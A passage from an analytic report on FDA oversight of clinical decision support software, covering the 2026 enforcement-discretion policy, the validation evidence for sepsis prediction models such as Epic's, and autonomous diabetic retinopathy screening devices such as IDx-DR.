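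In both cases, a change in the data the program uses or in the urgency of the decision makes the program subject to enforcement. The program can give exactly one answer both before and after that change.

The FDA also deleted its statement that risk scores fail Criterion 3, and added several risk scores to the examples of software it would not regulate, including one that estimates a patient's risk of death and complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. In 2022, the only two device examples that failed solely because they gave a specific output were the opioid program and the program that identified one chemotherapy drug, and neither is among the 2026 device examples. The FDA replaced the chemotherapy program with an exempt one that uses the same kinds of patient information to tell the clinician that the patient is in the group for which a drug is approved. For a doctor,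 the practical difference between that message and one identifying a single drug may be small.

The FDA kept its warning about automation bias but moved it to Criterion 4. It removed the claim that single answers make the bias more likely, but cited no evidence against that claim.

### Who decides that there is only one option

The FDA does not specify who decides this or by what standard. In practice the developer decides first, as with the other criteria.

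The FDA's wording can be read in two ways. The condition is that "only one option is clinically appropriate", which suggests that every alternative must be unsuitable. But the FDA introduces its examples as software that provides "only one recommendation that is clinically appropriate", which could describe a program that gives one of several appropriate recommendations.

The examples fit the looser reading better. Doctors can often choose among several reasonable antibiotics, especially before a laboratory has identified the bacteria, and the antibiotic program's listed inputs do not include a laboratory result. Clinicians can also disagree about when chronic back pain justifies seeing a surgeon. A risk score is not a treatment option. If the looser reading is right, the condition excludes very little.

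Another FDA example is software that suggests diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values, and may show only one when the alternatives are "highly improbable". Presumably the software makes that judgement for each patient. If it wrongly dismisses the correct diagnosis, the clinician sees only a wrong one, whereas a list might have included the correct one further down. The old rule was most useful in such cases. The FDA now relies on the clinician to notice the error from the information disclosed under Criterion 4. A developer could measure how often its software hides the correct diagnosis, but the FDA does not make its discretion conditional on such a test.

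Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, agreed that the FDA had sometimes been too conservative about low-risk software, but warned that risk scores and likely diagnoses could endanger patients if developers had not properly validated them. Morgan (2026), in *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now*, expected that many generative AI tools that offer diagnostic suggestions could now reach clinics without FDA authorization, which they probably needed under the old policy.

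### How secure the new policy is

Gonzalez and Newberger could not see why the FDA had used enforcement discretion when it could have interpreted Criterion 3 more broadly. Enforcement discretion gives developers the same result for now, but the FDA can withdraw it more easily. Software that gives a single answer is still legally a device, so the FDA could resume enforcement without the formal finding and order that the government would need to regulate exempt software.

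The policy's history gives developers some reason for caution. The FDA proposed discretion for non-serious conditions in 2019 and left it out of the final text three years later. Makary had resigned by June 2026, as RealClearHealth's *The FDA's AI Double-Talk* (2026) noted, and a later commissioner may see the matter differently. In August 2026, the AHA asked the FDA to make the flexibility permanent in its guidance. That change would reassure hospitals, but the FDA could still revise the guidance later.

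The FDA issued the January revision without first asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger considered unusual for changes of this size. The coalition had made a similar complaint about the 2022 guidance, although the FDA had published two drafts before that one. Nobody outside the agency had a formal chance to ask what "only one option" meant, or how far ahead a risk score must look, before the new policy took effect. The FDA accepts a score for future heart problems but would regulate one that covers the next 24 hours, and Gonzalez and Newberger could not tell where the cutoff is between the two. People can submit comments now, but the FDA warns that it may not act on them until it next revises the document.

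A cautious developer still has a reason to show a list of recommendations. Software that shows a list and meets the other criteria is not a device, whereas software that shows a single recommendation depends on the FDA continuing not to enforce the law.

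## Sepsis alerts: when there is no time to check

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Treatment has to start quickly. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that links each hour of delay to a 4% increase in mortality. The early signs, such as fever and a fast pulse, are common in other illnesses, so many US hospitals run software that monitors patients' records and warns staff of possible sepsis.

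The FDA uses sepsis alert software as an example of a device. An alert may rely on ordinary medical information and come with a good explanation, but the FDA holds that a clinician who must act immediately cannot independently review the reasons for it.

### Why urgency rules out review

Besides the shortage of time, the FDA points to automation bias, which it says increases in urgent situations because people cannot adequately consider other information. Its only source is the 2004 conference paper by Cummings that it once used to justify its rule against single answers. The paper fits this claim better than it fit that rule, because it is about time-critical decision support, but it comes from aeronautics.

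The law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* points out that the paper predates the widespread use of smartphones, and that physicians make urgent decisions throughout their careers. The paper's age is a fairly weak objection, because people may be just as prone to over-reliance as they were in 2004. Doctors' experience is a stronger objection, because a doctor who has treated hundreds of septic patients may recognise a bad alert without reading any explanation, and findings from aeronautics may not apply to them.

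According to BioWorld's *EBG's Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software*, Thompson, the lawyer who later petitioned against the 2022 guidance, objected that the FDA had added time-critical decisions to the legal definition of a regulated device. Congress's four criteria do not mention urgency. The FDA could reply that a developer cannot intend clinicians to review advice they have no time to review. That reply is convincing for a cardiac arrest, but less so for a warning that arrives several hours before a patient develops sepsis.

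### From Criterion 3 to Criterion 4

In 2022 the FDA addressed urgency under Criterion 3, which requires software to support a clinician's decision. One of the agency's conditions for meeting that criterion was that the software "is not intended to support time-critical decision-making", according to Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Clinical Decision Support Software a Medical Device* (2022). JD Supra's *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* explains that the FDA considered urgency and automation because they help to show whether software informs a clinician's judgement or replaces it.

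On 6 January 2026, the FDA moved this reasoning to Criterion 4 but left a reference to urgency in its discussion of Criterion 3. Two days later, lawyers at Polsinelli wrote in *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (National Law Review, 2026) that the remaining reference might be an oversight. The FDA deleted it in the 29 January version, calling the change a "minor correction". In March, Faruq and Deoras confirmed that urgency still counts under Criterion 4 but no longer under Criterion 3.

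The move matters because the FDA's new enforcement discretion for single answers covers only products whose sole failure is Criterion 3. If urgency had stayed under Criterion 3 alone, the developer of a sepsis alert could have argued that the policy covered its product. Now an urgent alert also fails Criterion 4, so the policy does not apply.

### Where the FDA draws the line

The FDA does not say how many hours make a decision time-critical. Cooley gives 24 hours as an illustration, but the FDA uses that figure only in its example of a heart-risk calculator. The calculator falls under the enforcement discretion policy if it predicts future heart problems in general, but fails Criterion 4 if it uses the same information to predict an event in the next 24 hours.

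Although a clinician could check the inputs equally easily in both cases, the likely response differs. A doctor can discuss a long-term risk at the next appointment, but may have to send a patient to hospital immediately if a heart attack seems likely today.

The two versions of the lung transplant example differ in several ways. The FDA's enforcement discretion covers the 90-day and one-year risk score, which helps patients and doctors plan. The agency would enforce device requirements on software that uses near real-time measurements to predict death during surgery or the hospital stay and is meant to guide an immediate increase in care. Faruq and Deoras list only Criterion 4 as the reason, although near real-time measurements sound much like the signals that Criterion 1 excludes.

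The line is least clear in the FDA's example of a program that uses information such as daily heart rate, oxygen level and blood pressure to predict whether a patient will need hospital care for heart failure. The FDA calls this time-critical, but does not say how far ahead the program predicts. If the readings arrive once a day, the clinician presumably has at least a few minutes to look at them.

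Yet the FDA exempts the step-counting program for chronic lung disease. Both programs use daily measurements to watch for a chronic illness getting worse, but the heart-failure program predicts a hospital stay, while the lung-disease program lists follow-up options. A developer of heart-failure software might therefore try replacing the prediction with a list, though the FDA has not said whether that would be enough for an exemption.

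Software used in an urgent setting is not automatically a device. The FDA exempts standard sets of orders for admitting patients to critical care. It also exempts software that warns of low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug. It does not exempt a program that assesses whether a patient already has digoxin poisoning and indicates the antidote.

### Epic's sepsis model

Epic Systems sells electronic health record software and had 42% of the US acute care market in 2024, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. In 2018 it released a sepsis model that hospitals could use within their existing record system. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100, and the hospital can set a threshold above which staff receive an alert. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it without FDA authorisation.

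In the best-known outside test of Epic's sepsis model, published in 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan studied 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients (HealthDay, *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question*, 2021). They measured the model's AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic's model scored 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 on Epic's own fact sheet (Becker's Hospital Review, *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*). At an alert threshold of 6, it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis (a sensitivity of 33%) and raised alerts in 18% of all hospitalisations.

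Part of the gap came from how each side defined sepsis. One of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which the Michigan team considered too imprecise about when sepsis began (University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*).

The first version also used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis. A doctor who suspected an infection and ordered antibiotics could receive an alert based partly on that order. The alert would seem to confirm the doctor's suspicion but add little evidence. In a later Michigan study, the model did no better than chance when researchers used only data from before patients received treatment or tests, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

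*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that earlier validations at different hospitals had found AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83. In a September notice, Epic (2021) pointed to more favourable evidence from an independent study, in which its warning system led to faster antibiotics and better patient outcomes. These findings are compatible, because even a mediocre alert can help if it prompts staff to look again at a patient they would otherwise have left waiting.

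In 2022 Epic released a second version, which each hospital can train on its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. It did nearly as well when the researchers counted only scores from before a clinician ordered antibiotics, a body fluid culture or a lactate test, all signs that someone already suspected sepsis.

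False alarms remained common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged encounters involved sepsis. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours.

Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in Massachusetts, ran the second version silently in 2024, so its alerts could not influence the doctors whose decisions helped to define the outcome. Dutta and colleagues analysed 198,494 encounters there. At one threshold, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases under the definition most common in research, with a median of 3.4 hours' warning, but only 11% of the encounters it flagged involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.89 overall, but fell to 0.75 when they kept only predictions made before the first lactate order.

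These figures only partly fit the FDA's reasoning. A warning that arrives three hours early usually leaves a doctor time to read the patient's chart. When most alerts are false, staff may also learn to ignore them, which is the opposite of over-reliance. But the FDA also worries about clinicians who fail to act because no alert appeared. At 60% sensitivity, four in ten patients with sepsis trigger no alert in time, and a better explanation on the screen cannot help their doctors because they have no recommendation to review.

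### The tools that went through the FDA

The Sepsis ImmunoScore, made by the Chicago company Prenosis, was the first AI sepsis tool to receive FDA authorisation. The FDA (2024) granted Prenosis's De Novo request on 2 April 2024, about 11 months after receiving it. The software uses up to 22 items from the patient's record to calculate a risk score for sepsis that is present or may develop within 24 hours, and places the patient in one of four risk categories. It does not send alerts, according to Fierce Biotech's *Prenosis nabs de novo nod for AI-powered sepsis risk tool*.

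Its intended use is much narrower than that of Epic's model. Clinicians may use it only for patients they already suspect of having sepsis and for whom someone has ordered a blood culture, and they must not base a judgement on the score alone.

Prenosis tested the software on 746 patients, and three physicians decided which of them had sepsis. Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore* reports an AUROC of 0.81 or 0.84, depending on how the study combined the physicians' opinions, against a target of more than 0.75. Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues reported in *FDA-authorized AI/ML tool for sepsis prediction* that the score also identified patients at risk of critical illness with high accuracy.

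Ranking ImmunoScore below Epic's second version for its lower AUROC would be misleading. Epic's model scores everyone, including many patients who are plainly not septic and so are easy to classify. At Mass General Brigham, its AUROC dropped from 0.89 to 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department, who were generally sicker than those sent home.

FDA review kept the clinician in the process. The agency named over-reliance as one of the risks of this type of software and set special controls to limit it. Developers must show that users can interpret the results safely and must display the information users need to do so. Much of that information resembles what the FDA recommends under Criterion 4, but the developer must also prove how well the software performs and keep monitoring it after sale.

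The second authorisation was for a product closer to Epic's. On 30 April 2026 the FDA (2026) cleared Bayesian Health's sepsis flag through a 510(k), with ImmunoScore as the predicate. The software continuously monitors adults in emergency departments and hospitals, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis, and uses 115 inputs, compared with ImmunoScore's 22. The FDA accepted that these differences raised no new questions about safety and effectiveness.

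Bayesian Health tested its device on 7,732 encounters at four hospitals. The device flagged 185 of the 233 encounters with sepsis, a sensitivity of 79.4%, and left 89.5% of the others unflagged. The company's preset target was for the lower end of the statistical uncertainty range to exceed 80% for both figures. The device missed this target because the lower end for sensitivity was 74.2%. The FDA cleared it anyway, citing its overall performance, including the accuracy of individual flags, which was 11.7% across 1,895 flags.

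Company officials say the device detects sepsis before a clinician suspects it, according to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*, but the main test results do not establish this. The test counted a flag as correct if it came within 24 hours before or after sepsis began. The device's inputs also include medications and requests for specialist advice, which can reflect that a doctor already suspects sepsis.

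The FDA has also cleared other kinds of sepsis products, such as IntelliSep, a test that measures substances in a specimen from a patient with suspected sepsis (FDA (2025)).

### Similar software, different treatment

| | Epic's model, version 2 | Sepsis ImmunoScore | Bayesian Health's flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Adults in emergency departments and hospitals | Adults with suspected sepsis and a blood culture order | Adults in emergency departments and hospitals |
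| Output | A score every 15 minutes, which can trigger alerts | A score and one of four risk categories | A "Sepsis Risk High" flag |
| Route to market | Spread without FDA authorisation | De Novo, 2024 | 510(k), 2026 |
| Main evidence | 227,091 encounters, studied after hospitals had adopted it | 746 patients, studied before authorisation | 7,732 encounters, studied before clearance |

Epic's model and Bayesian Health's flag do much the same job, but only Bayesian Health's has gone through FDA review. Epic's model now has much more independent evidence behind it, though most of it came after doctors were already using the model. The Michigan study appeared three years after the first version's release. Premarket review would at least have required Epic to test the model against a justified target before selling it, although a product can miss such a target and still be cleared, as Bayesian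 Health's was.

The FDA's 2022 guidance counted risk scores as devices, but MedTech Dive reported in 2024 that hospitals were using sepsis tools without FDA review. In August 2025, according to Epic, 731 hospitals were using the second version of its sepsis tool and more than 100 health care organisations still used the first. Any action the FDA may have taken against Epic in the meantime had not ended the use of either version.

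Ignorance can hardly explain the lack of enforcement, since researchers had published the first version's failings in a leading medical journal. Enforcement could also disrupt patient care. Wong and colleagues could not run both versions silently for comparison because their hospitals depended on the models to care for patients. Responsibility is also less clear for the second version, because Epic designs the model but hospitals train it on their own data and choose the alert threshold.

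Hospitals also used Bayesian Health's software before the FDA cleared it. Several health systems, including the Cleveland Clinic, deployed it in 2023 under the FDA's Breakthrough designation, according to 24x7's *FDA Approves AI Early Warning System Hospital Sepsis Detection*. That designation gives a developer faster and closer contact with FDA reviewers, but does not itself permit it to sell the device.

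Developers of sepsis alerts cannot easily avoid the time-critical rule by predicting further ahead. At the four health systems Wong and colleagues studied, the typical patient with sepsis met the definition less than half a day after arriving, so a 90-day forecast would be useless as an alert. Both authorised prediction tools use a 24-hour window. Lengthening the window is more realistic for heart disease, where a long-term risk score is useful. At the FDA's 2022 webinar, Sendak asked about training an algorithm to predict early enough, so at least one developer had considered this approach.

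It is easier for a company to change what it claims its product does. In April 2023 the Swedish company AlgoDx announced that the FDA had accepted its De Novo application for NAVOY Sepsis, a machine-learning program that predicts sepsis in intensive care (AlgoDx, 2023). In July 2024 the FDA cleared a much simpler AlgoDx product, NAVOYCDS, which calculates qSOFA, a standard score that gives one point each for low blood pressure, fast breathing and reduced alertness (FDA, 2024). AlgoDx did not need to provide clinical test results, and the clearance states that the product is not for diagnosis or treatment decisions.

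The company's publicity made larger claims. AlgoDx (2024) announced the clearance of "sepsis detection software" that provides early warnings. Medical Device Developments' *AlgoDx gets FDA clearance for NAVOY CDS sepsis detection software* described a product that uses 20 parameters, not the three in the FDA's clearance. A doctor who read only the publicity could easily think that the FDA had reviewed a sepsis predictor.

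## IDx-DR: a diagnosis without a clinician reading the image

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. It usually worsens slowly, and treatment works best before the patient notices symptoms, so doctors recommend regular eye examinations for people with diabetes. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports that fewer than half of US patients have them as often as recommended.

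IDx-DR lets a primary care clinic screen patients' retinas during an ordinary visit. In April 2018 it became the first autonomous diagnostic AI the FDA authorised in any field of medicine. Its maker, IDx, is now called Digital Diagnostics and sells the product as LumineticsCore (Digital Diagnostics, *FDA permits marketing of LumineticsCore® (formerly known as IDx-DR)*). Retinal screening, unlike a sepsis alert, leaves plenty of time for a clinician to check the result, but IDx deliberately designed the system to work without that check.

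### One screening visit

A clinician orders the test for an adult who has diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. A nurse or medical assistant usually performs it. In the company's main trial, the operators had never photographed an eye before and were given four hours of training.

The operator uses a desktop camera, the Topcon NW400, to take two photographs of each eye. One is centred on the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and the other on the macula, which provides sharp central vision. A program on the clinic's computer sends the four images to the company's servers. IDx-DR uses no other information about the patient.

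One algorithm first checks the photographs' focus, colour and exposure, and whether they show the right part of the retina. If they are not good enough, the operator retakes them. In the trial, after three failed attempts the operator gave the patient eye drops to widen the pupils, then made up to three more attempts. About 65% of participants needed only one set of photographs, and 24% needed drops.

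A second algorithm then looks for signs of disease. It has separate detectors for microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels), bleeding and fatty deposits. A machine-learning step then combines their findings into a single result. This takes less than a minute, according to Digital Diagnostics.

The software has three possible outputs, which Innolitics lists from the FDA's 2021 clearance of an updated version. If it detects more than mild retinopathy, the instruction is to refer the patient to an eye care professional. If it does not, the instruction is to screen again in 12 months. If the images are too poor to analyse, the clinic should immediately retest or refer the patient.

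Only the interpretation of the image is autonomous. Clinic staff still choose the patient, explain the result and arrange the referral, and an eye doctor decides on any treatment. *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI* (Goldstein, Weitzman and colleagues, 2023) described how four US health centres organised this work. At some, the doctor gave patients the result, while at others the operator did. Three of the four had no eye specialists of their own and had to arrange in advance where to send patients.

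The FDA-reviewed labelling tells physicians to review IDx-DR's results. But few family doctors are comfortable judging a retinal photograph themselves, so one who sees "not detected" has little to review. The lack of a clinician reading the image matters most when the result is negative. A patient with a false positive sees an eye doctor, who can correct the mistake before treating anything, but a patient with a false negative may not be checked again for a year.

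### The pivotal trial

Ten primary care sites enrolled 900 people with diabetes between January and July 2017, and 892 of them completed every step. The trial excluded anyone who reported persistent vision loss, blurred vision or floaters, so its results apply to people without symptoms.

After the clinic's operator got a final output from IDx-DR, a professional photographer examined the same patient with a different camera. The photographer widened the patient's pupils if the operator had not already done so, then took four pairs of stereo images of each eye, covering more than twice the area that IDx-DR analyses. The photographer also took an optical coherence tomography (OCT) scan, which measures the thickness of the retina.

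These images went to the Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center, which grades retinal images for many large clinical trials. Three experienced readers graded the photographs by majority vote on a standard severity scale, without knowing IDx-DR's results. "More than mild" disease meant level 35 or higher on that scale, or swelling of the macula, in at least one eye.

The reading centre had no complete grading for 40 participants, and IDx-DR gave no usable result for another 33. That left 819 people whose results could be compared:

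| | Disease, according to the reading centre | No such disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR: detected | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| IDx-DR: not detected | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| Total | 198 | 621 | 819 |

Sensitivity was 87.4% (173 of 198) and specificity was 89.5% (556 of 621). Both exceeded the thresholds of 85% and 82.5% that IDx had discussed with the FDA beforehand.

Those thresholds were less strict than they sound, because the trial formally tested only whether true sensitivity exceeded 75% and true specificity exceeded 77.5%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so true sensitivity could be a few points below the 85% threshold. Bayesian Health's target for its sepsis flag required the lower end of the confidence interval to exceed the threshold. IDx would have met that standard for specificity but not for sensitivity.

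In the table, 173 of the 238 people IDx-DR flagged had the disease (a positive predictive value of 72.7%), and 556 of the 581 it cleared did not have it (a negative predictive value of 95.7%).

About 24% of these participants had the disease, a higher share than many clinics would find. If a clinic screened 1,000 people, 100 of whom had the disease, IDx-DR with the same accuracy would catch 87, miss 13, and wrongly flag 94 of the 900 others. The positive predictive value would fall to 48%, and the negative predictive value would rise to about 98%.

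Results in practice may be worse than in the trial. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (Hanhart, Celi and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in eye care, reported positive predictive values of 12% to 51% for screening where 10% to 15% of patients have the disease. The trial's accuracy would give 48% to 60%, so the bottom of the reported range implies screening much less accurate than IDx-DR's in the trial.

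IDx-DR detected everyone at level 43 or above, including all 16 people with proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced form. Its misses on the photographic standard were mostly milder cases, which a second test a year later might catch. It did less well on swelling visible on the OCT scan, missing 3 of the 19 people with swelling at the centre of the macula.

The 33 people without a usable result should also be counted, because 10 of them had the disease. If a clinic refers all 33, as the labelling requires, screening catches 183 of 208 people with the disease, or 88%. Specificity falls to 86%, because 23 people without the disease are also referred. If the clinic sends all 33 home instead, screening catches only 83% of people with the disease. For the 40 people without a complete grading, Abràmoff and colleagues assumed the worst case, that IDx-DR was wrong about every one of them. Sensitivity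 then fell to 80.7%, and specificity was 89.8%.

IDx paid for the trial, and some of the paper's authors were affiliated with the company. They designed the trial with advice from the FDA. To limit the company's influence, an outside firm locked the software before the trial began and kept IDx from seeing the results until the data were final. A contract research organisation managed the data. These precautions make tampering unlikely, though an independent team might have chosen different patients or a stricter target.

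### Why the paper gives 87.2% and 90.7%

The headline figures in the published paper come from a method specified in advance, logistic regression, which is a statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes. They therefore differ slightly from the figures in the table.

The sensitivity estimate uses a Firth adjustment, which reduces bias in small samples. In a model with no predictor variables, the adjustment amounts to adding half a patient to the correct results and half to the incorrect ones, which gives 173.5 out of 199, or 87.2%.

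The change in specificity comes from how the trial recruited patients. Partway through, it began seeking out people with poorly controlled blood sugar to find enough cases of retinopathy. Of the 621 people with no more than mild disease, 218 joined this way. The model's estimate of specificity without this extra recruitment was 90.7%.

Specificity was 89.5% for all 621, so it must have been about 87% among the 218, perhaps because more of them had mild retinopathy close to the cut-off. The regression estimate is a better guide than the raw trial count to specificity in an ordinary clinic.

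### What the FDA required without a reader

IDx submitted its De Novo request on 12 January 2018, and the FDA granted it on 11 April, 89 days later. The decision created a new class II category, the "retinal diagnostic software device", under 21 CFR 886.1100.

According to the FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics reproduces, the agency was concerned about false positives, false negatives and operators who fail to supply good images. It set special controls to limit these risks. Each control deals with a problem that a clinician looking at the photographs might otherwise notice, although the FDA does not describe the controls as substitutes for a clinician reading the images.

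| Problem | What a reading clinician might do | Special control |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm reaches the wrong result | Compare the result with the photograph | Clinical testing of sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values, with confidence intervals |
| The photograph is blurred or shows the wrong area | Reject it and ask for another | A training programme, tests of whether the training works, and data on how results vary with the operator and camera |
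| A software fault produces an incorrect patient report | Notice that the report does not fit the image | A hazard analysis, protection against failures of each component, and a cybersecurity process |
| An update makes the software less accurate | Notice that its results have become less reliable | A protocol defining which changes could significantly affect safety or effectiveness |
| The photograph shows a different disease | Recognise it and refer the patient | A warning not to screen for other diseases |
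| The patient takes a screening result as the final word | Explain its limits | A warning that follow-up care is critical |

The safeguard for other eye diseases is the weakest replacement for clinician review, because a warning doesn't detect them. In the trial, IDx-DR did not flag 6 of the 11 participants with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, or 13 of the 26 with deposits or pigment changes that can indicate macular degeneration. An eye specialist viewing the same photographs would probably have noticed some of these signs. Abràmoff and colleagues estimated that about 2 of the 819 participants might have had glaucoma and gone without a referral.

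The FDA responded that patients should still see an eye care professional as usual, which would also catch some of the retinopathy that IDx-DR missed. But the agency saw better access to screening as the device's main benefit. The people who gain most from it are those who don't see an eye doctor every year, so they are the least likely to have missed retinopathy caught this way.

Under Criterion 1, IDx-DR would be a device even with a reader, but making it autonomous changed what IDx had to prove.

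IDx had to show that its software was accurate by itself, using images that beginners took in ordinary clinics. It also had to get a result for nearly everyone, and it did so for 96.1% of the participants whom the reading centre had graded. A company that sells a reading aid can test the doctor and the software together, and can expect the doctor to discard bad photographs. IDx might have needed some of its evidence even if a doctor had read the images, since the FDA also required clinical performance data for the Sepsis ImmunoScore, which a doctor interprets.

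Sensitivity was about ten points lower in the trial, which tested the whole process, than in a laboratory study, where an almost identical version of the software reached 97% on a set of images. In the laboratory study, experts judged the same photographs as the software, so disease outside the frame could not count as a miss. The trial also used images taken by newly trained staff. If the FDA had accepted the laboratory figure, clinics would have expected about 3 missed cases per 100 patients with the disease, but the trial found about 13.

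### A narrow task

IDx-DR checks for one disease, using images from one model of camera, and gives a yes-or-no answer. If it cannot give an answer, it refers the patient to a person. Each of these limits reduces the amount of judgment that would otherwise be needed from a clinician.

Regulation probably explains part of this. The special controls require accuracy data on the disease the device is meant to detect and evidence of how results vary with the camera, so adding a second disease or camera would mean more testing. The updated versions of IDx-DR that the FDA cleared in 2021 and 2022 still worked only with the Topcon NW400. The company provided no new clinical data for the 2021 version, which mainly changed the interface, including adding on-screen guidance for operators. For the 2022 version, it reanalysed data from the original trial, and Innolitics reports a sensitivity of 87.7%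 and a specificity of 90.1%.

The same design also made medical sense. Abràmoff and colleagues point out that strong evidence supports early detection of diabetic retinopathy, but not of glaucoma or macular degeneration. The yes-or-no answer matches the American Academy of Ophthalmology's guidelines, which recommend yearly follow-up for people with mild retinopathy or none, and closer attention for everyone else. Because the disease progresses slowly, a missed case is less dangerous than a missed case of sepsis.

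Referring patients whose images are unusable is safe for them, but it can become expensive. Hanhart and colleagues found that 12% to 43% of photographs were unusable when clinics did not widen the pupils, compared with 3.4% when they did. If a clinic could not get usable images for 250 of 1,000 patients, it would refer more people for that reason than the 181 IDx-DR would flag in the earlier example.

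A company can also automate other parts of the examination and keep the human reader. Eyes On Eyecare (2025) describes a system from identifeye HEALTH that automates camera settings, image capture and quality control, then sends the images to remote readers for interpretation. The company doesn't have to prove that software can make the diagnosis alone, but the patient may have to wait. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, say that remote readers often review images days or weeks after the visit and find many of them unusable, when the patient has already left and can't be photographed again. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues also say that expert readers are the most costly part of remote screening. Speed and cost therefore gave companies reasons to remove the reader, even though this made the device harder to authorise.

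### Later autonomous devices

Later products could enter by 510(k), but the special controls for this category require clinical data, so IDx's competitors also ran trials.

Eyenuk's EyeArt was next. The FDA cleared it in 2020 after a trial of 915 patients at seven primary care and four ophthalmology sites, according to Optometry Today's *FDA approves AI technology for diabetic retinopathy screening* (2020). It had 96% sensitivity and 88% specificity for more than mild retinopathy. EyeArt has a separate output for sight-threatening retinopathy, which gives a clinic some idea of which referrals are urgent. That output had 92% sensitivity and 94% specificity.

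According to Innolitics, the first version of EyeArt worked only with a Canon camera. Innolitics' *EyeArt v2.2.0* reports results for a later version on both Canon and Topcon cameras. The study needed to support the additional camera was smaller than the original trial, with 171 participants. On the Topcon camera, sensitivity for more than mild disease was 94.4% and specificity was 91.1%.

The FDA cleared AEYE-DS, from AEYE Health, in November 2022 for use with the same Topcon camera as IDx-DR. Innolitics lists the device's targets as more than 82% sensitivity and more than 87% specificity. The sensitivity target was lower than IDx-DR's and the specificity target was higher, so the FDA did not hold every device in the category to the same targets.

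AEYE Health reported a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 91% for AEYE-DS. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues, several of whom work for the company, present these figures as an improvement on IDx-DR. However, the sensitivity is based on only 57 patients with the disease, of whom AEYE-DS detected 53, and its confidence interval of 83% to 97% overlaps with IDx-DR's. AEYE-DS had a lower positive predictive value than IDx-DR (60% compared with 73%) because only 12.3% of its participants had the disease. At that prevalence, IDx-DR's positive predictive value would be about 54%.

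Dvey-Aharon and colleagues also stress that AEYE-DS needs only one photograph of each eye. In Innolitics' summary of the 2022 clearance, the same accuracy figures come from two photographs per eye, so it is unclear whether this trial tested the one-photograph procedure.

In April 2024 AEYE-DS became the first fully autonomous system cleared for use with a handheld camera, according to a company announcement in Healio's *FDA clears fully autonomous AI for portable diabetic retinopathy screening* (2024). In the larger of its two handheld studies, which screened 365 people, sensitivity was 93% and specificity 89%. The FDA addressed its clearance letter to Ahava Stein, a regulatory consultant who also co-wrote the paper.

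Digital Diagnostics tested its software on Baxter's RetinaVue 700, a handheld camera that is cheaper than the desktop model but photographs a smaller area at lower contrast. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2024) analysed 567 participants from eight primary care sites and reported a sensitivity of 81.5% and a specificity of 82.2%, both lower than on the desktop camera. The paper, whose authors included people affiliated with Digital Diagnostics and Baxter, described FDA clearance as still to come.

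They argued that the less accurate system could still find more disease if more clinics used it. Dividing 87.2% by 81.5% gives 1.07, so the handheld version would find more cases if it screened over 7% more people with the same rate of disease. This calculation leaves out false alarms. Among 1,000 people of whom 100 have the disease, the handheld version would wrongly flag about 160, compared with 94 for the desktop version. Whether finding more cases justifies the extra false alarms depends mostly on how many of the people screened would otherwise have had no examination.

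The same trial gives some of the best available evidence on what a human reader would have added. Experts at the Wisconsin reading centre graded the handheld photographs that the software had analysed, and the researchers compared both sets of results with the fuller examination. The software detected disease in 79.6% of affected eyes and the experts in 67.2%. Of the 60 eyes with sight-threatening disease, the software missed 14. The experts missed those 14 and 9 others, mainly because the damage was outside the photograph.

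The experts were much better at recognising healthy eyes, with a specificity of 99.8% compared with the software's 88.4%. If they could have overruled the software, they would have removed nearly all of its false alarms and probably some of its correct findings. They could not have used those photographs to detect disease in any of the 14 eyes the software missed, so a better camera would have helped those patients more than a clinician checking the result.

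### Liability and payment

When a doctor reads an image with the help of software, the doctor is the obvious person to blame for a missed diagnosis. With IDx-DR, no doctor reads the image, and a family doctor would have good reason to refuse responsibility for a retinal diagnosis made by a machine. Digital Diagnostics accepts liability for system failures and misdiagnoses, according to Goldstein and colleagues, all four of whom worked for the company.

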